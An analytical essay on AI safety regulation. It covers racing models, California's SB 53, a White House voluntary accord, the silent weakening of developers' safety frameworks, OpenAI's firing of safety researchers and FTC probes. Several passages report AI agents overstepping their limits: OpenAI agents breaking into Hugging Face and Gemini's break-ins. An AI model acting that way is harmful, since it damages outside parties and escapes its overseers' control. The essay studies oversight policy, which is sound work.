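If one developer is much more careless than the rest, a law's share of total testing costs can differ from the share of harm it prevents. Suppose eight developers should run a testing programme and seven already do. Making the eighth comply adds an eighth of the total cost. If its models account for half of the industry's expected harm, the law could prevent far more than an eighth of that harm.

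California's legislators found that some developers' reporting was inadequate. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, gives the example of the French company Mistral, whose documentation for its Mixtral 8x7B model included benchmark scores but few details of safety testing. However, Mistral was far too small for California's SB 53 to cover.

A law can also stop developers from cutting back on testing later. If every developer tests fully today, a law adds almost nothing to this year's costs or safety. If there is a one-in-five chance that a developer would otherwise drop its testing programme next year, the law's expected cost and benefit that year are each a fifth of the programme's full cost and benefit. Supporters can therefore argue that a law that adds little cost now could still be valuable later.

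Licensing is an exception that favors opponents, because a developer that already runs every test may still have to prove it to an official and wait for an answer. In the earlier example, a 30-day wait cost the developer about $220 million in profit, even if the official learned nothing new. A licensing rule could therefore be both expensive and redundant, which is unlikely for a duty to publish a plan.

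### Why competition may reduce testing

Developers might test less than they would like because they fear losing customers to a faster rival. The table gives invented annual profits, in millions of dollars, for two developers that each choose whether to test fully or cut their tests.

| | B tests fully | B cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 100, B 100 | A 60, B 130 |
| **A cuts tests** | A 130, B 60 | A 80, B 80 |

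If B tests fully, A earns $30 million more by cutting tests and launching first. If B cuts tests, A earns $20 million more by cutting them too. B faces the same choice, so both cut tests and earn $80 million each, although each would have earned $100 million if both had tested fully. They earn less because accidents become more common and neither gains a lead.

A penalty of more than $30 million for cutting tests would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is much too small to change the developer's choice in this example, but Europe's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover could be large enough. If regulators detected only one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed $300 million to have the same effect.

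The table describes a single launch, but real developers compete repeatedly. A developer that cuts its tests gains $30 million once, then loses $20 million in each later round if its rival responds by cutting too, so it is worse off after two such rounds. Fear of this response could keep both developers testing without a law if each can see what the other does.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculated how far a race could lower safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success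 at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The "enmity", e, is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team also adds that amount of risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n with n teams. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety.

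With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams and greater enmity between them both make the race more dangerous. So does information, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. This complicates the case for disclosure, because rivals can learn how close they are from published tests of a model's abilities. Publishing safeguards, by contrast, could help teams cooperate. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take more precautions than they otherwise would, and such an agreement is easier to keep if each team can check the others' safeguards.

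In the first column, all teams choose the same level of safety. A rule that raised this level equally for everyone would make a disaster less likely without changing any team's chance of winning, so every team would gain. But a foreign team that ignored the rule would gain an advantage, which is the argument opponents of regulation make about China.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race and one winner, while real developers release several AI models a year and can lose customers after an accident, which probably makes them more careful than the model predicts. But the model also treats a disaster as the worst possible outcome for the team that caused it, whereas in reality most of the damage can fall on people outside the company.

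### Weak rules on only one company

A rule can make products less safe if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for customers such as hospitals. The developer first chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist can then add more. Their shared revenue rises with the safety of the final product, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

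In their example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without any rule. A legal minimum of 0.49, applied only to the specialist, lowers it to 0.49. The developer knows that the specialist has to reach the minimum however little safety the model has when it arrives, so it can cut its own spending. If the two companies split revenue equally, the results are:

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist | Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist |
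|---|---|---|---|
| Safety the developer builds in | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety of the final product | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The weak rule barely lowers safety, but the specialist now pays for all the safety work and so makes almost no profit. The developer saves that expense and earns more. Laufer and colleagues proved that in this kind of game, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue, some minimum just below the unregulated level always backfires. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire.

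The last column has the opposite result. Strong rules on both companies double the product's safety and increase both companies' profits. Without the rules, each company would like the other to invest more but could not trust it to do so. This may be one reason developers ask for regulation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) called for a national framework based on the state safety laws.

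These results depend on three assumptions: customers pay more for safer products, companies always obey the law, and both the developer and the specialist can do the safety work. The third is doubtful for catastrophic risks. A hospital-software company can check a model's advice on doses, but it cannot stop other people from using the same model to attack a bank. If only the developer can reduce a risk, a rule that binds specialists does not let the developer leave that work to them.

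SB 53, like the other state frontier laws, regulates the developer, so the theorem is not evidence against it. The theorem is a better argument against the proposal in Congress to override state laws on building AI models while leaving state rules on their use in place. If nothing replaced the overridden laws, the remaining rules would fall mostly on the specialists.

### A White House accord without penalties

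The voluntary commitment that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is a test of whether developers will restrain themselves without a law. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An independent committee of each company's board is to receive the auditors' reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

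The White House announced no means of enforcing its safety accord with major AI developers, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it was a start and that the companies might do more.

If the companies keep the promises they made in the accord, they will undergo outside audits, which California's SB 53 does not require. But the audit reports go to the board, so the public may never learn what the auditors found. Microsoft, which Brookings expected SB 53 to cover, is not among the accord's six signatories.

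In the two-developer example, a promise without a penalty does not change the profits. Regular meetings could still help if they let each company see whether its rivals are keeping their promises. The accord is too recent for outsiders to judge whether the audits are thorough.

### Published plans and how developers change them

Safety frameworks offer a longer record. Twelve developers have published one since a government summit on AI in Seoul in 2024, most of them before any law required it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of successive framework versions. Of the substantive changes to these commitments, 75% weakened or removed them.

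By a strict standard, 64% of the material changes to developers' commitments were "silent", meaning that the developer did not say in its account of the revision what had changed and in which direction. By a lenient standard, which accepts a vague mention, 30% were silent. Under the strict standard, 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

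Developers varied widely in how they disclosed changes to their frameworks. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons of its main framework since version 2.2, so readers can see every edit. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Developers also altered the text of nine files but kept the same web address or version number.

These findings make it risky to assume that today's voluntary effort will last, but they do not show that developers tested less. A company may drop a promise to run a useless test, or keep running a test it no longer promises. The coding is also open to question. A language model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first pass, although Anthropic was one of the companies studied. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the others, but no second person coded the entries independently.

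Outside groups also score developers' transparency. Zhu cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that transparency improved at first and then declined, and another study that scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Such scores make it easier to spot companies that lag behind, but they mostly rate what a company has written, so a developer can improve its score by writing a better document.

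How much developers do voluntarily also differs from one duty to another. All the leading developers run tests, and most publish a framework. They report incidents less reliably. Google, for example, did not disclose Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper asked about them. A law would therefore add more by requiring incident reports than by requiring tests that developers already run.

### Pressure on testing inside OpenAI

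In September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Duball writes that, according to emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The competition models would predict this. But competition evidently does not decide every case. OpenAI delayed its newest model that week over safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), and Anthropic held back Mythos in April although no law required it to.

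A dispute at OpenAI in October raised doubts about how freely its staff could work with outside evaluators. The company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Balesni had also helped investigate.

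The fullest account comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer, Balesni wrote a proposal that companies should not build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom OpenAI had authorised him to speak to. On 1 September a news site published design details of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI began a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

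The researchers deny sharing confidential information with any outsider, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the news site. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake, and reported it immediately. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as calling the stated reason "pretextual".

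OpenAI says all three violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it says its inquiry found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter described. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. It agreed with the letter's recommendations on outside assessors and readable reasoning.

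Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. Both could be partly true, since a company may have a sound reason to dismiss someone and still frighten the remaining staff. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside evaluators, and he wants clear rules on how staff may do so.

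Voluntary access has nevertheless grown since then. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff much the same access as its own employees, except to certain information, including model designs. OpenAI has run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, though METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. A law can set firmer terms. Illinois's law, for example, entitles auditors to unredacted documents. California's whistleblower rules would help less, because they protect employees who report dangers to the authorities or within the company but do not mention conversations with an outside evaluator.

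### What changed after SB 53

The clearest change since January 2026 is that developers have written documents to comply with the law. On 28 May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. OpenAI describes the framework as the plan that SB 53 requires and says that it meets "baseline legal requirements". In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its safety work and includes practices that go beyond the law.

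Anthropic likewise has a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy. Keeping two documents may limit what the law achieves. WSGR Data Advisor (2025) notes that SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. A company therefore has a reason to put its modest promises in that framework and its ambitious ones in the voluntary document, which it can weaken more easily. The ban on misleading statements may still cover both documents, and ZwillGen, a law firm, warns that misleading statements can now lead to civil liability.

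The legal document is not always easier to check, either. Anthropic's compliance framework lists the changes in its four versions from December 2025 to July 2026. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot verify the list. SB 53 requires a developer to explain why it changed its framework, and Zhu proposes that the law should also require a list of every change.

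California's rules also leave some choices to the company. Marchetti (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, reports criticism that OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the risks in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. SB 53 would not have prevented this, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. The European rules do cover large-scale manipulation.

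The law has also given critics a standard to hold developers to. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The accusation does not establish a violation, but before 2026 California had no fine for a developer that departed from its safety framework.

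Another Californian law, AB 2013, suggests that developers can comply with a loosely worded disclosure requirement without revealing much. The law requires them to describe their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with a short, general document, and that Google published a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services.

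None of this shows whether developers test more because of SB 53. The European code of practice took effect at about the same time, and the break-ins of 2026 would have led companies to tighten their procedures anyway. Researchers could extend Zhu's method by comparing how often developers weaken their legally required frameworks and their voluntary ones. If the law prevents backsliding, developers should weaken the required frameworks less often.

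### What enforces a voluntary promise

People who see no need for a law reply that a developer that breaks its promises faces consequences other than legal penalties. The events of 2026 partly support them. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. After METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. On 12 September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. No statute required this. But the pressure followed a public disaster, and a failure that stays secret cannot damage a developer's reputation.

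Business customers can demand evidence before they buy. An opinion article in the Observer argues that companies naturally require stronger controls when they start to use AI on a large scale. It also argues that a developer should not judge its own models alone while the market rewards being first. Customers mostly care about risks to themselves. A bank will check whether a model leaks account details, but it has little reason to pay for a test of whether strangers could use the model to make a pathogen.

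Insurers could do more, because they pay when an insured developer harms someone else. An insurer could require outside tests and charge careless developers more, as it does for buildings without sprinklers. But an insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so it has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond that. A developer's incentive is limited in a similar way, because it can't lose more than it owns.

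Consumer protection law can make some voluntary promises enforceable. If a company tells customers that outsiders test every model and then skips the tests, it may have deceived them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this law nationally, confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies one day after the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive acts, and such investigations can lead to civil penalties, according to ABC News (2026, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency later demanded documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under consumer protection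 laws.

Deception cases punish false promises, so a company can avoid them by promising less. If the FTC pursued only broken commitments, the developers that promised the most would face the greatest legal risk, while one that promised nothing would face little. A duty to publish closes that gap because developers can't choose to stay silent.

Some voluntary testing may depend on the prospect of a law. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products. Companies had made safety and ethics work more routine, but staff still lacked training and consistent support from their employers. The review recommends using the expectation of regulation to push companies to build up this work. Most of the studies rely on interviews and cover far more than frontier models, so they don't show how much testing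 at OpenAI or Google depends on the threat of a law. If much of it does, developers would test less than they do today once lawmakers promised never to regulate them.
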